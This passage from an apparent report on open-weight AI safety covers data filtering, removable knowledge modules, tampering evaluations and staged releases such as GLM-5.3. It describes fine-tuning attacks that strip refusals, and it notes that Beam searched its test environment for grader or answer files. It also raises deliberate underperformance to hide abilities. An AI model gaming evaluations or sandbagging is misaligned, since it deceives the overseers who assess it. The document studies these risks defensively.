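Some results for text are even less encouraging. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then fine-tuned the model on medical papers. A one-billion-parameter model needed only 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that removing whole documents gave only about 1.5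 times as much resistance to fine-tuning as unlearning with RMU.

These figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably partly because of the choice of test. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, while answering WMDP questions requires particular facts. Nobody has compared the two measures on the same models, so the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found may not hold in general.

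Both teams also improved on simple filtering. Rathi and Radford removed individual medical words and phrases from documents and left the rest. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then needed 13 times as much fine-tuning to recover medical knowledge as one treated with RMU. Glarou and Jaggi removed whole documents, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they added a step that used some of those documents to make the model worse at predicting the removed medical text. This raised the number of tokens needed for recovery twentyfold, to 2.09 million, which is still only 0.01% of the tokens used in pre-training.

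### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Filtering gives a developer one model that lacks the hazardous knowledge, which is a problem if vaccine researchers need that knowledge. Training a second model for them would roughly double the cost. Modular training avoids a second training run by putting selected knowledge in a part of the network that the developer can delete before release.

When Amodei wrote in July that there might be promising ways to make open-weight models safer, his example was research by Anthropic and AE Studio. The paper is by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. It builds on *Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced a way to control which weights learn from which data. The calculation in each enlarged layer is a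 sum:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

- $h_{\text{in}}$ and $h_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers that enter and leave the layer.
- $E_1$ is the general part of the layer, and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules for sensitive subjects.
- $m_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is switched on and 0 if it is off. The general part is always on.

When the model trains on virology text, it uses both the general weights and the virology module to predict the next word. Training always updates the module, but in the main experiment it updated the general weights only half the time, so most virology knowledge accumulates in the module. On general text, the training program occasionally switches on a random module so that the model learns to work with or without it. The developer deletes the virology module to produce the public version.

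Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. Deleting a module removed its subject about as thoroughly as filtering that subject out of the training data, with little effect on general ability. One training run gave 16 possible combinations of modules, while filtering would require training a separate model for each.

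Roland and colleagues also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the gap between a model with the virology module and one without it widened as the models grew. They measured that gap by how early in its training an unfiltered model of the same size had reached the same performance. However, they note that larger models were still better at the removed subject than smaller ones, and a potential attacker cares about absolute ability.

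Their attack was also mild: it used about half a million tokens of fine-tuning on each removed subject, roughly 1/600 of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect a better-equipped attacker to recover at least part of the knowledge. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

It is also uncertain whether the separation survives post-training, which Roland and colleagues did not test. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) reports that it can survive in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only some of its parts, called experts. The developer trains certain experts on hazardous subjects and removes those experts from the public version. According to the paper, hazardous knowledge does not spread during later fine-tuning because the model keeps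 sending related text to the same experts.

A developer that wants to produce only one version of a model and publish it gains little from modules, since filtering is simpler. Modules are more useful to a developer that also wants to offer the full model to vetted laboratories, though it then has to keep the complete weights secret.

### Can search or reasoning fill the gap?

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts that information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave models each question with the abstract of a paper containing the answer. Models trained on filtered data did well on these questions. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences worked when an attacker fine-tuned the model first.

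O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the information with a search tool doesn't need the model to provide it. This is true of a single fact, but it is less reassuring when someone needs to combine results from fifty papers or work out why an experiment failed, which is where a capable model could help an amateur most. Anyone running an open-weight model can also connect it to any search engine or private collection of documents.

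A strong model might also work out what the filter removed. Thinking Machines suspects that this is hard in biology, because much of the relevant knowledge consists of specific findings, such as which reagents and conditions worked in a particular procedure. Models learn such facts from documents and can't easily deduce them. But the company admits that general reasoning may transfer well enough for a capable model to deduce them anyway. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models can piece together knowledge from hints scattered through their training data. They consider it an open question whether a model can develop dangerous abilities from text that passed a filter.

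The experiments so far can't settle whether dangerous knowledge can be left out during training. Filtering generally had a larger relative effect on larger models, but the largest language model in these public studies had 6.9 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many. Most of the tests also measured recall or text prediction, so they would not show whether a model could work out a missing step by reasoning for several hours.

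### What filters miss and what researchers lose

A filter can miss hazardous documents as well as remove useful ones. Roland and colleagues simulated the first problem by hiding the labels on half of their training data, so the filter missed the unlabelled sensitive text. The filtered model performed as well on the subjects it was meant to exclude as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through training. For GRAM, the figure was 60%. Once a module has begun to specialise in virology, it also seems to absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text.

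Real filters must also handle hazardous text in many languages, and the same paragraph may be harmless in a textbook but useful in a weapons manual. Developers can filter more aggressively, as O'Brien and colleagues did, but this removes more of what legitimate researchers need. Rathi and Radford found that, for the same reduction in medical ability, removing words and phrases reduced a model's biology ability less than removing whole documents did. Even so, their largest model became slightly worse at biology. A real virology filter could hurt vaccine designers more, because they need much of the same knowledge as weapons makers.

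Filtering also can't replace refusal training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as producing abuse or trying to comply with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. However, Rathi and Radford found that a model trained on data with medical words removed learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than an unfiltered model. One trained without medical documents refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones.

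### Would it work for hacking?

Hacking knowledge overlaps with ordinary work more than dangerous biological knowledge does. Finding mistakes in how a program handles memory and writing good code both require knowing how programs should handle memory. A filter that removed this knowledge would ruin the model for programmers, including those who repair security flaws. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive hacking as an unsolved problem.

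The GRAM results don't show that dangerous knowledge can be left out during training. Roland and colleagues trained their cybersecurity module on research papers and measured how well the model predicted similar papers. The general part of the model learned from a large collection of ordinary code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting security papers, but they did not test whether it could still break into computer systems.

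A developer could more easily leave out deliberate practice, such as the training in finding vulnerabilities that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3. The model would probably be less dangerous on release, but an attacker could add this training later with computing power and a set of vulnerable programs, without needing secret documents.

Filtering training data also cannot remove information that did not exist when the developer trained the model. Attackers can supply that information later, as with the newly published corrections that GLM-5.3 used against Firefox.

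## How can a model be tested before its weights are released?

Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot rely on refusals or filtered training data to prevent misuse. The developer needs to know before release how much harm someone could do with the model after altering it. A few companies have tried to measure this by training copies of their own models to comply with dangerous requests and comparing them with models people can already download. The results so far have been fairly reassuring, but they depend heavily on the comparison the developer chooses. A model that passes will also still be public when people have better tools for altering it.

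### Why developers should test an altered copy

Developers of earlier open models often estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this can be misleading because it measures only the version the developer ships. In one test, they gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts score roughly 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after further training it scored higher than the experts.

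Worst-case testing means removing a model's safeguards, training it for the dangerous task, and measuring what it can do. Seger and her colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that the people who attack a model to find its weaknesses need to be able to fine-tune it before release. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) likewise proposes altering models to assess their risks before deployment.

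Tse and colleagues write that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. Simulated tampering gives a better estimate, but their claim that it gives "tighter upper bounds" is a little too strong, because someone more skilled may succeed where the testers' attack failed.

Testers also have to decide which kinds of attackers to imitate. Tse and colleagues describe four kinds of people who might misuse an open model: ordinary users with published jailbreaks, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with money and expertise comparable to the model developer's. An open release gives all four access to the model, and ordinary users can also download versions that a professional team has altered, so a test that imitates only ordinary users will miss much of the danger.

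Many developers are vague about what kind of attacker they assume when they test a model, according to Zhang (2026) in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University. Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time before testing starts. Otherwise, a developer can choose the attacker after seeing the results. Medical researchers similarly write down how they will analyse a trial before they run it.

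### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker was a technically expert group that could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They studied biology and hacking but left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from a dangerous level and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

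The researchers first removed gpt-oss's refusals, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. It then refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to search the web while it reasoned, and gave it a mixture of public and private biology questions. They built one exercise in which OpenAI's closed model o3 inserted mistakes into laboratory protocols and gpt-oss had to find them. For hacking, they trained a copy on 264 puzzles from security competitions, gave it a computer terminal and security tools, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

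The researchers mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful extra help to create known biological threats. If the altered gpt-oss could do no more than o3, it should be below that level too. To see what the release would add to existing open models, the researchers also compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

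These were the results of OpenAI's own biology tests:

| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written questions on creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
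| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

The altered model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. On four further tests run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly three to five percentage points higher than DeepSeek's model with web search.

Training gpt-oss for hacking barely improved its performance. The altered model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. On simulated networks, every model failed unless the testers gave it hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early, and the training did not fix these problems. Wallace and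 colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level puzzles. That many failures might be acceptable to someone searching open-source code on a private machine, but they would probably expose someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already available, without advancing the frontier much. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

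If anything, the comparison with other open models overstated how much gpt-oss added to what they could already do, because the researchers did not give those models the same hostile training, which might have improved their results. There is more reason to doubt that the researchers found the most gpt-oss could do. They used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not try restoring the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker who used larger training sets, better tools or the missing documents might get further.

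### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

In 2026 Thinking Machines assessed two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, before releasing them. Its own staff tested what the models knew about weapons and hacking and whether they could use that knowledge. The staff also tried harmful requests in 17 languages, some as images or audio. In each area the models performed about as well as other open models.

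The company then gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the models detected that they were being tested. Scale AI tested general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the models responded to vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. None found anything that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open models, and those that assessed safeguards did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker than those of existing open models.

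Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned copies of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran the weapons and hacking tests again. These copies were still comparable to existing open models.

To test gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it to perform dangerous tasks, whereas Thinking Machines describes only training its models to comply with harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their biology gains to removing refusals and adding web search, so a test like the one Thinking Machines ran on Inkling would probably detect much of the danger in biology. It would detect less if a model needed a lot of practice at a task it had not learned. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking by training it to find vulnerabilities, and an outsider could attempt the same with someone else's model.

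The Inkling assessment was broader in other ways. It covered self-harm and loss of control, and the company considered whether audio, images or easy customisation could make an existing danger more accessible even if the model was no more capable than its rivals. But the company's account gives no scores, so readers have to trust its judgement that "comparable" means close enough.

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that developers mostly use tests that were designed for closed models and don't account for the particular risks of open weights. They propose four approaches to testing open models in proportion to those risks. They then reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four criteria, and most met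 none.

### How to judge what a release adds

Both companies based their decisions largely on marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that this is the right way to judge the dangers of openness. Kapoor and colleagues had set out a method for doing it in 2024, borrowed from computer security:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
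2. Find out how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Identify the defences society already has, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defences, perhaps using open models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two kinds of misuse. The first was using a model to find software vulnerabilities automatically. They judged the marginal risk to be low because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. The second was making sexual images of real people without their consent. People had long done this with Photoshop, but open image models let someone with no skill produce pictures of a particular person, sometimes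 on a phone. The researchers judged this marginal risk to be considerable and found few plausible defences.

The hacking analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. The first assumption still holds for organisations with access to the best closed models. The second is much less certain now that GLM-5.3 has built working attacks on Firefox. The sixth step requires stating assumptions openly so that later readers can see which ones no longer hold.

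Kapoor and colleagues also applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Those six had not shown how much open models added to the dangers they described, though this did not mean the dangers were small. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh risks against the benefits of release and cannot assess a danger nobody has thought of.

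The result also depends on whether the developer compares its model with web search, the best open model, or closed models. Closed models are a doubtful baseline for an open release. If a terrorist could get the same answer from a closed model only by evading its filters and risking detection, a freely downloadable model still adds risk.

### How small additions accumulate

Even a sensible baseline can mislead if it moves. Small additions can then compound over successive releases, as Bengio and colleagues warned.

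Suppose a dangerous project has ten stages, and a novice using the best open model has a 60% chance of getting through each one. Five developers then release new models, one after another. All follow a rule that permits a release if the new model raises that chance by no more than seven percentage points over the best open model available at the time.

| Best open model | Chance of passing one stage | Rise over the previous model | Chance of finishing all ten |
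|---|---|---|---|
| Before the releases | 60% | – | 0.6% |
| Release 1 | 66% | 6 points | 1.6% |
| Release 2 | 72% | 6 points | 3.7% |
| Release 3 | 78% | 6 points | 8.3% |
| Release 4 | 84% | 6 points | 17.5% |
| Release 5 | 90% | 6 points | 34.9% |

If $p$ is the novice's chance of passing one stage, and the stages are independent, the chance of finishing all ten is $p^{10}$. Every release obeys the rule, but as $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the novice's chance of finishing rises from about 1 in 165 to more than 1 in 3. The rule compares each release only with the one before it, so no single comparison shows the full 30-point rise. Equal gains on the test also become more dangerous as the novice gets better, because the project fails if any one stage fails.

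Marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that of models already released, is a reasonable guide for a single developer, because withholding its model would not remove the earlier ones. But if all developers rely only on marginal risk, nothing limits the total risk as releases accumulate. Developers therefore also need a fixed baseline, such as the models available on a certain date, or a level of capability that no open model may exceed. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk for this reason, and Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

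Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a moving baseline to assess the company's first open model, Beam. It rates Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control, meaning that the model causes no material change relative to comparable open models. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open models. The lowest scored 48.3%, and 31% is enough to beat the median expert. Beam barely beat the next-best model, which scored 60.7%, but that is little evidence of whether it is safe for all 13 to be public.

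To get evidence beyond test questions, Reflection AI gave 20 people without scientific training five hours each to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3. They did no laboratory work. Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, a difference due mostly to one Kimi user who scored 56. The company concludes that neither model materially helps novices, but acknowledges that the trial was too small for statistical significance.

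That conclusion is plausible for most novices, but the trial had no group working without AI, so it could not measure what either model adds to ordinary research. The person who scored 56 also deserves more attention than most outliers, because if one novice in ten can make substantial progress with a model anyone may download, an average near zero is not very reassuring. But ten people per group are too few to tell whether that score was a fluke.

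### Concordia AI and Z.ai's risk framework

Tse and colleagues try to assess more than capability. Their framework for Concordia AI and Z.ai considers four factors together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model and what oversight they will have.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, including criminals, careless users and the model's own misbehaviour.
- **Enabling capability:** what a well-resourced group could get the model to do after altering it.
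- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for instance because companies screen orders for dangerous DNA.

The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much danger a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds that capacity. A model could therefore be too dangerous to release this year but acceptable later, once people have strengthened their defences. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) supports this part of the approach, describing a capability threshold as a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule, because two equally capable models can deserve different treatment if one has more substitutes or if defenders can respond to it faster.

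Tse and colleagues also argue that a danger threshold should be set at a lower level of capability for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer of an open model loses controls that would otherwise reduce the risk. They apply this lower threshold to the model's capability as released. A developer that has already tested an altered copy should avoid counting the missing safeguards twice, but it would still need some extra margin because it cannot monitor or ban users.

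After weighing the factors, the developer puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from altered versions | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further safeguards | Restricts access or opens it in stages |
| Red | The risk is unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release |

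In the yellow zone, the developer must reduce the risk before release or choose a more limited form of access. If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the developer cannot suspend access to it, so Tse and colleagues can recommend only responses by the wider community.

The framework's main weakness is that it leaves a lot to judgement. Tse and colleagues give no formula for combining the four factors, so two honest developers could place the same model in different zones. A formula would probably give false precision, since nobody can yet reliably measure a society's resilience.

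A second weakness is that the framework bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models that surpass them get the most intensive tests and outside audits, while those well below them get simpler checks. This saves small developers from needless work. But the best closed models keep improving, so a model could qualify for simpler checks while being more dangerous than anything that existed when the framework appeared. The framework has to rely on its fixed red lines to prevent this.

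### Who should set the limits and do the grading?

Those red lines come from a companion framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. OpenAI defined its own "High" level and judged that o3 was below it. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, the company chooses the reference class of comparable models for each new model. In each case, AI developers helped set a standard that developers apply to their own models.

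It makes sense to let developers do some of this testing, because they know their models best and some worst-case tests need resources that few outsiders have. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods and private biology questions. An outside group with a small budget might have removed the model's refusals, found little else and declared the model harmless.

A company that has paid to train a model has a strong reason to release it. Without falsifying anything, it can make the model look safer by choosing a favorable baseline or stopping a test attack a little early. Outside testers reduce this problem, but the developer usually selects them, limits their time, and, unless the law requires otherwise, decides how much of their work to publish.

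A better arrangement would have the developer carry out the expensive training and independent experts choose the attacker, the baseline and the passing score before anyone saw the results. The experts would also need access to the altered model to check whether the developer had tried hard enough. Government institutes could do much of this. UK AISI and CAISI already tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, although Moonshot still decided when to publish.

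Uncertainty would remain even if tests were graded independently. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests "can show that an AI system is dangerous" but not that it is safe. That same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive tests it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could release that model anyway and watch how people used it, but a developer publishing weights would have to decide with the same doubts and could not intervene later.

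### What tests miss when tools improve

What people can do with the same released weights changes over time. Someone may write better software for running the model as an agent, collect better training data, or combine the model with a newer one. Wallace and colleagues list several such improvements that they did not try. Reflection AI tested Beam's hacking ability with general-purpose software and says that a stronger setup could raise the score materially. The company still considers Beam too far from an autonomous attacker for this to change the model's rating, which may be right for today's tools.

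Tse and colleagues recommend retesting whenever a model's training, tools or form of release changes materially. That works well while the developer is making the changes, but after release, thousands of other people can make them without telling anyone. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that a risk assessment should allow for such developments, but no one has a dependable way to predict how much a published model will improve over, say, two years.

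Testing every altered version of a model is unrealistic. Casper and colleagues point out that new models appear continuously and vary widely in design, and that tampering tests are expensive because each model must be fine-tuned. Hosting platforms already struggle to identify models that break their rules. Testers could focus on the most capable or most downloaded derivatives, but they would miss those that people share privately.

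Tests can also be less reliable if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. During Reflection AI's biology tests, Beam searched its environment for files whose names suggested graders or expected answers. It found nothing useful, and there was no sign that the search affected its scores. A more capable model might find something useful, or might deliberately perform poorly to hide an ability that a later user could bring out.

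Developers can partly allow for all this by leaving a margin between the most dangerous result they obtained and the most dangerous they would accept. OpenAI had some margin in 2025 because its altered model was generally weaker than o3, which was below the company's limit. The margin should be larger for a model that people will probably keep using and improving for years. Developers can also let selected outsiders fine-tune the model before releasing the weights, as in some staged releases, and see how much the outsiders improve it before deciding whether to release them.

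## What forms of access lie between a closed model and a free download?

A developer with doubts about its test results has options between publishing the weights and keeping the model closed. It can let people use, adapt or study the model while the weights stay on its own machines, or send the weights only to people it has approved. Solaiman describes six levels of access, from fully closed through staged, hosted, API and downloadable to fully open. Tse and colleagues think developers should often ask which release channel suits a model, and not only whether to release it. The options in between keep many of the benefits of openness, but people still need the developer's permission.

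### How much control the developer keeps

With monitored inference, as used for ChatGPT and Claude, the developer runs the model and can filter requests and close accounts. Users need no special hardware, so many people can benefit from the model. But they have to send their data to the developer, can change the model only as far as the service allows, and lose it if the developer withdraws it.

Hosted fine-tuning lets customers train a model further without receiving its weights. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, in which customers supply their own data and decide what the training should reward. The company argues that this provides most of the benefits of openness while letting the company monitor use, maintain safeguards and revoke access. That is roughly true for a business that wants a model suited to its own work, but less true for a hospital whose records cannot leave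 the building or a government that fears losing the service. Customers can also train away a model's safeguards, so hosted fine-tuning is riskier than inference alone, although the developer can test each customised model before anyone uses it.

A developer can also let vetted researchers examine the weights on machines it controls. For experiments that do not need the raw weights, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recommends sandboxes, which are isolated environments where researchers can work with a model but cannot copy it. Vetted inspection preserves much of the outside scrutiny that open release allows, but the developer chooses the researchers. Thinking Machines credits public weights with the discovery that suppressing a single direction in a model's internal activations removes its refusals. The same researchers could have made this discovery through a vetted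 programme, but only if the developer had happened to admit them.

The next option is gated download, in which the developer sends the weights only to approved users. Özcan and colleagues suggest this for models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. They point to dbGaP, a US archive of genetic data, and UK Biobank, which holds volunteers' health data. Both give access only to trusted researchers and hold them to security standards. Approved users get nearly everything a free download offers, including privacy and a copy that nobody can take back, but they cannot share improved versions with the public, and everyone else gets no access. In a shorter essay, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel add that developers might restrict the weights to approved uses. Without some technical lock, developers would have to rely on users' promises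 to comply.

People can download an open-weight model without permission, but they still need hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, meaning whether a developer makes something available, from access, which also depends on people's resources and on how usable and useful the system is to them. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, too many for most people's machines. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, it had 94,403 downloads by 2 September, while GLM-5.3-Flash, a related model less than half its size, had 441,348. A small school may therefore get more from a cheap hosted service than from a free download. However, the hardware requirement is poor protection against misuse, because within days other people had published compressed copies of GLM-5.3 that need less memory.

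### When should a developer open access further?

Thinking Machines proposes releasing models in stages. A model might start with hosted access for a limited group, then move to monitored use by the general public, and eventually become a free download, though the company does not treat that last stage as inevitable. At each stage, the developer should choose the most open option the evidence supports.

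Each stage serves a different purpose. Defenders with early access can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the model. If they can fine-tune it, they can also build their own tools, as the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge did when they fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws for the competition, which was run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Vetted researchers can study how the model fails. Monitored public use then shows the developer what people try to do with the model while the developer can still stop them.

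*Beyond the Binary* proposes sorting models into tiers by risk. Most would remain free to download, while the most dangerous would go only to credentialed researchers or to nobody outside the developer. Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes to set the thresholds, and they recommend safety cases, which are structured arguments that link a claim of safety to the evidence for it. The two proposals fit together fairly well because a tier sets how far a developer may open a model today, and the stages produce evidence that could justify moving it to another tier.

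Neither proposal says how much evidence is enough. Thinking Machines lists this among its open questions, along with how to treat uncertainty, what should halt a release, and how to measure whether society is ready. It plans to publish a more detailed framework. Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds to the institutes and admit that applying the medical-database model to AI "would require careful new design". Reasonable conditions might look like this:

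| Next form of access | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Monitored inference | Outside testers rarely get past the filters, and the developer can find and close abusive accounts |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The developer can recognise harmful training jobs and retests customised models |
| Inspection by vetted researchers | Researchers can do useful work without being able to copy the weights |
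| Gated download | Recipients can protect the weights from theft, and a leak would do tolerable harm |
| Free download | Altered copies stay well below a fixed danger limit, and defenders have repaired most of what the model helped them find |

Low misuse during monitored access should count for little in a company's final decision on whether to release a model's weights. People who know the company is watching may behave better than they would in private, and serious attackers may wait for the weights. The company would learn more from the requests its filters blocked than from the harm that got through.

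### The release of GLM-5.3

The clearest example of a staged open release is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities, but the model card, *GLM-5.3*, says its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, but delayed publishing the weights for about two weeks.

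Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that Z.ai would use the delay to complete security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. The company had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screened risky requests and monitored the model's work. Z.ai also planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users through a "trusted access" programme.

The partners had exclusive access only briefly. Z.ai opened its API to paying developers on 19 August, five days after announcing the model, according to 钛媒体's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？*. It announced the release of the weights on the evening of 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). noze dates their publication to 25 August, so the files may have gone up before that second announcement. The weights therefore came out between eleven and fourteen days after the model was announced.

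The licence for GLM-5.3's weights lets almost anyone run, change and sell the model. However, a company that sells access to models and has, with its affiliates, more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months must pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. This gives Z.ai some say over how the largest cloud companies host the model, but those are also the hosts most likely to have security teams already. Small hosts don't need a review, even if they run the model without filters.

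Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay an open release. He took the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing these risks. Concordia AI later wrote its risk framework with Z.ai and used the GLM-5.3 release as an example in it, so neither is disinterested. Still, the delay was a departure from publishing a model on the day it was ready.

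Z.ai's staged release was weaker than the kind Thinking Machines describes, because Z.ai announced the length of the delay before the assessments were finished. A developer that has announced a date can still cancel if something alarming turns up, but cancelling would be embarrassing. Outsiders also had little chance to influence the decision, because CAISI and Fasano et al. published their assessments in the second half of September, when anyone could already download the model.

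Much of the protection could also last only as long as the delay, because request screening, monitoring and trusted access work only on Z.ai's own service. The company acknowledged on launch day that it would lose control of the model once the weights were public, Axios reported. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Z.ai's guardrails as temporary and contrasts them with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, objected more sharply. He warned on 17 August that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. OpenAI sells competing models, but Z.ai's admission supports part of his criticism.

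### What can defenders do in two weeks?

Z.ai presented the release as a way to give more people defensive tools. As part of what it called an "open shield", it promised to audit selected open-source projects, provide model access for defensive work, and run a programme in which maintainers can have a GLM model scan their code. On launch day it also opened a disclosure site for the roughly 2,400 flaws its models had found, over 1,000 of which it rated critical or high in severity.

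Z.ai found those flaws before the two weeks began, so the delay gave maintainers extra time to work through a backlog they might already have known about. They had to confirm each flaw, write a fix, check that it broke nothing else and publish a new version. A paid team could do much of this in two weeks, at least for the worst flaws, but a volunteer with a full-time job would struggle. Users would still have to install the update.

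Deploying fixes, the last step, is the slowest. *A year to fix security*, a jyn.dev post about the threat from cheap hacking models, argues that frontier models can now find and fix vulnerabilities faster than people can, and that "the hard remaining part is deploying the fixes". GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox are consistent with this, because they relied on fixes that had not yet reached users. Mozilla published those fixes after Z.ai had released the weights, so a window before the release could not have dealt with them. Delaying a release can reduce the number of existing flaws, but it cannot protect code that changes every week.

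Anthropic gave the defenders in Project Glasswing months to use Claude Mythos Preview before anyone could download a similar model. They had already searched a lot of critical software, so Z.ai's two-week window could add less. It was probably most useful to projects that Glasswing had missed.

Two weeks is enough to warn people, scan important programs and patch services run centrally by one company, but too short for hospitals and factories with old equipment. A better rule would tie the length of the delay to defenders' progress. For example, Z.ai could have said it would publish the weights once maintainers had fixed 90% of the critical flaws its partners found, with an outer limit so that one neglected project could not block the release forever. Thinking Machines warns that stages must also move quickly enough for the lessons to remain relevant, which is a fair concern when rivals may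 publish a similar model within months.

### Why one leak defeats a gated download

Gated download has a simpler problem than staged release. Every approved user holds a complete copy, and only one of them has to lose it. If each of $n$ users has an independent chance $p$ of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

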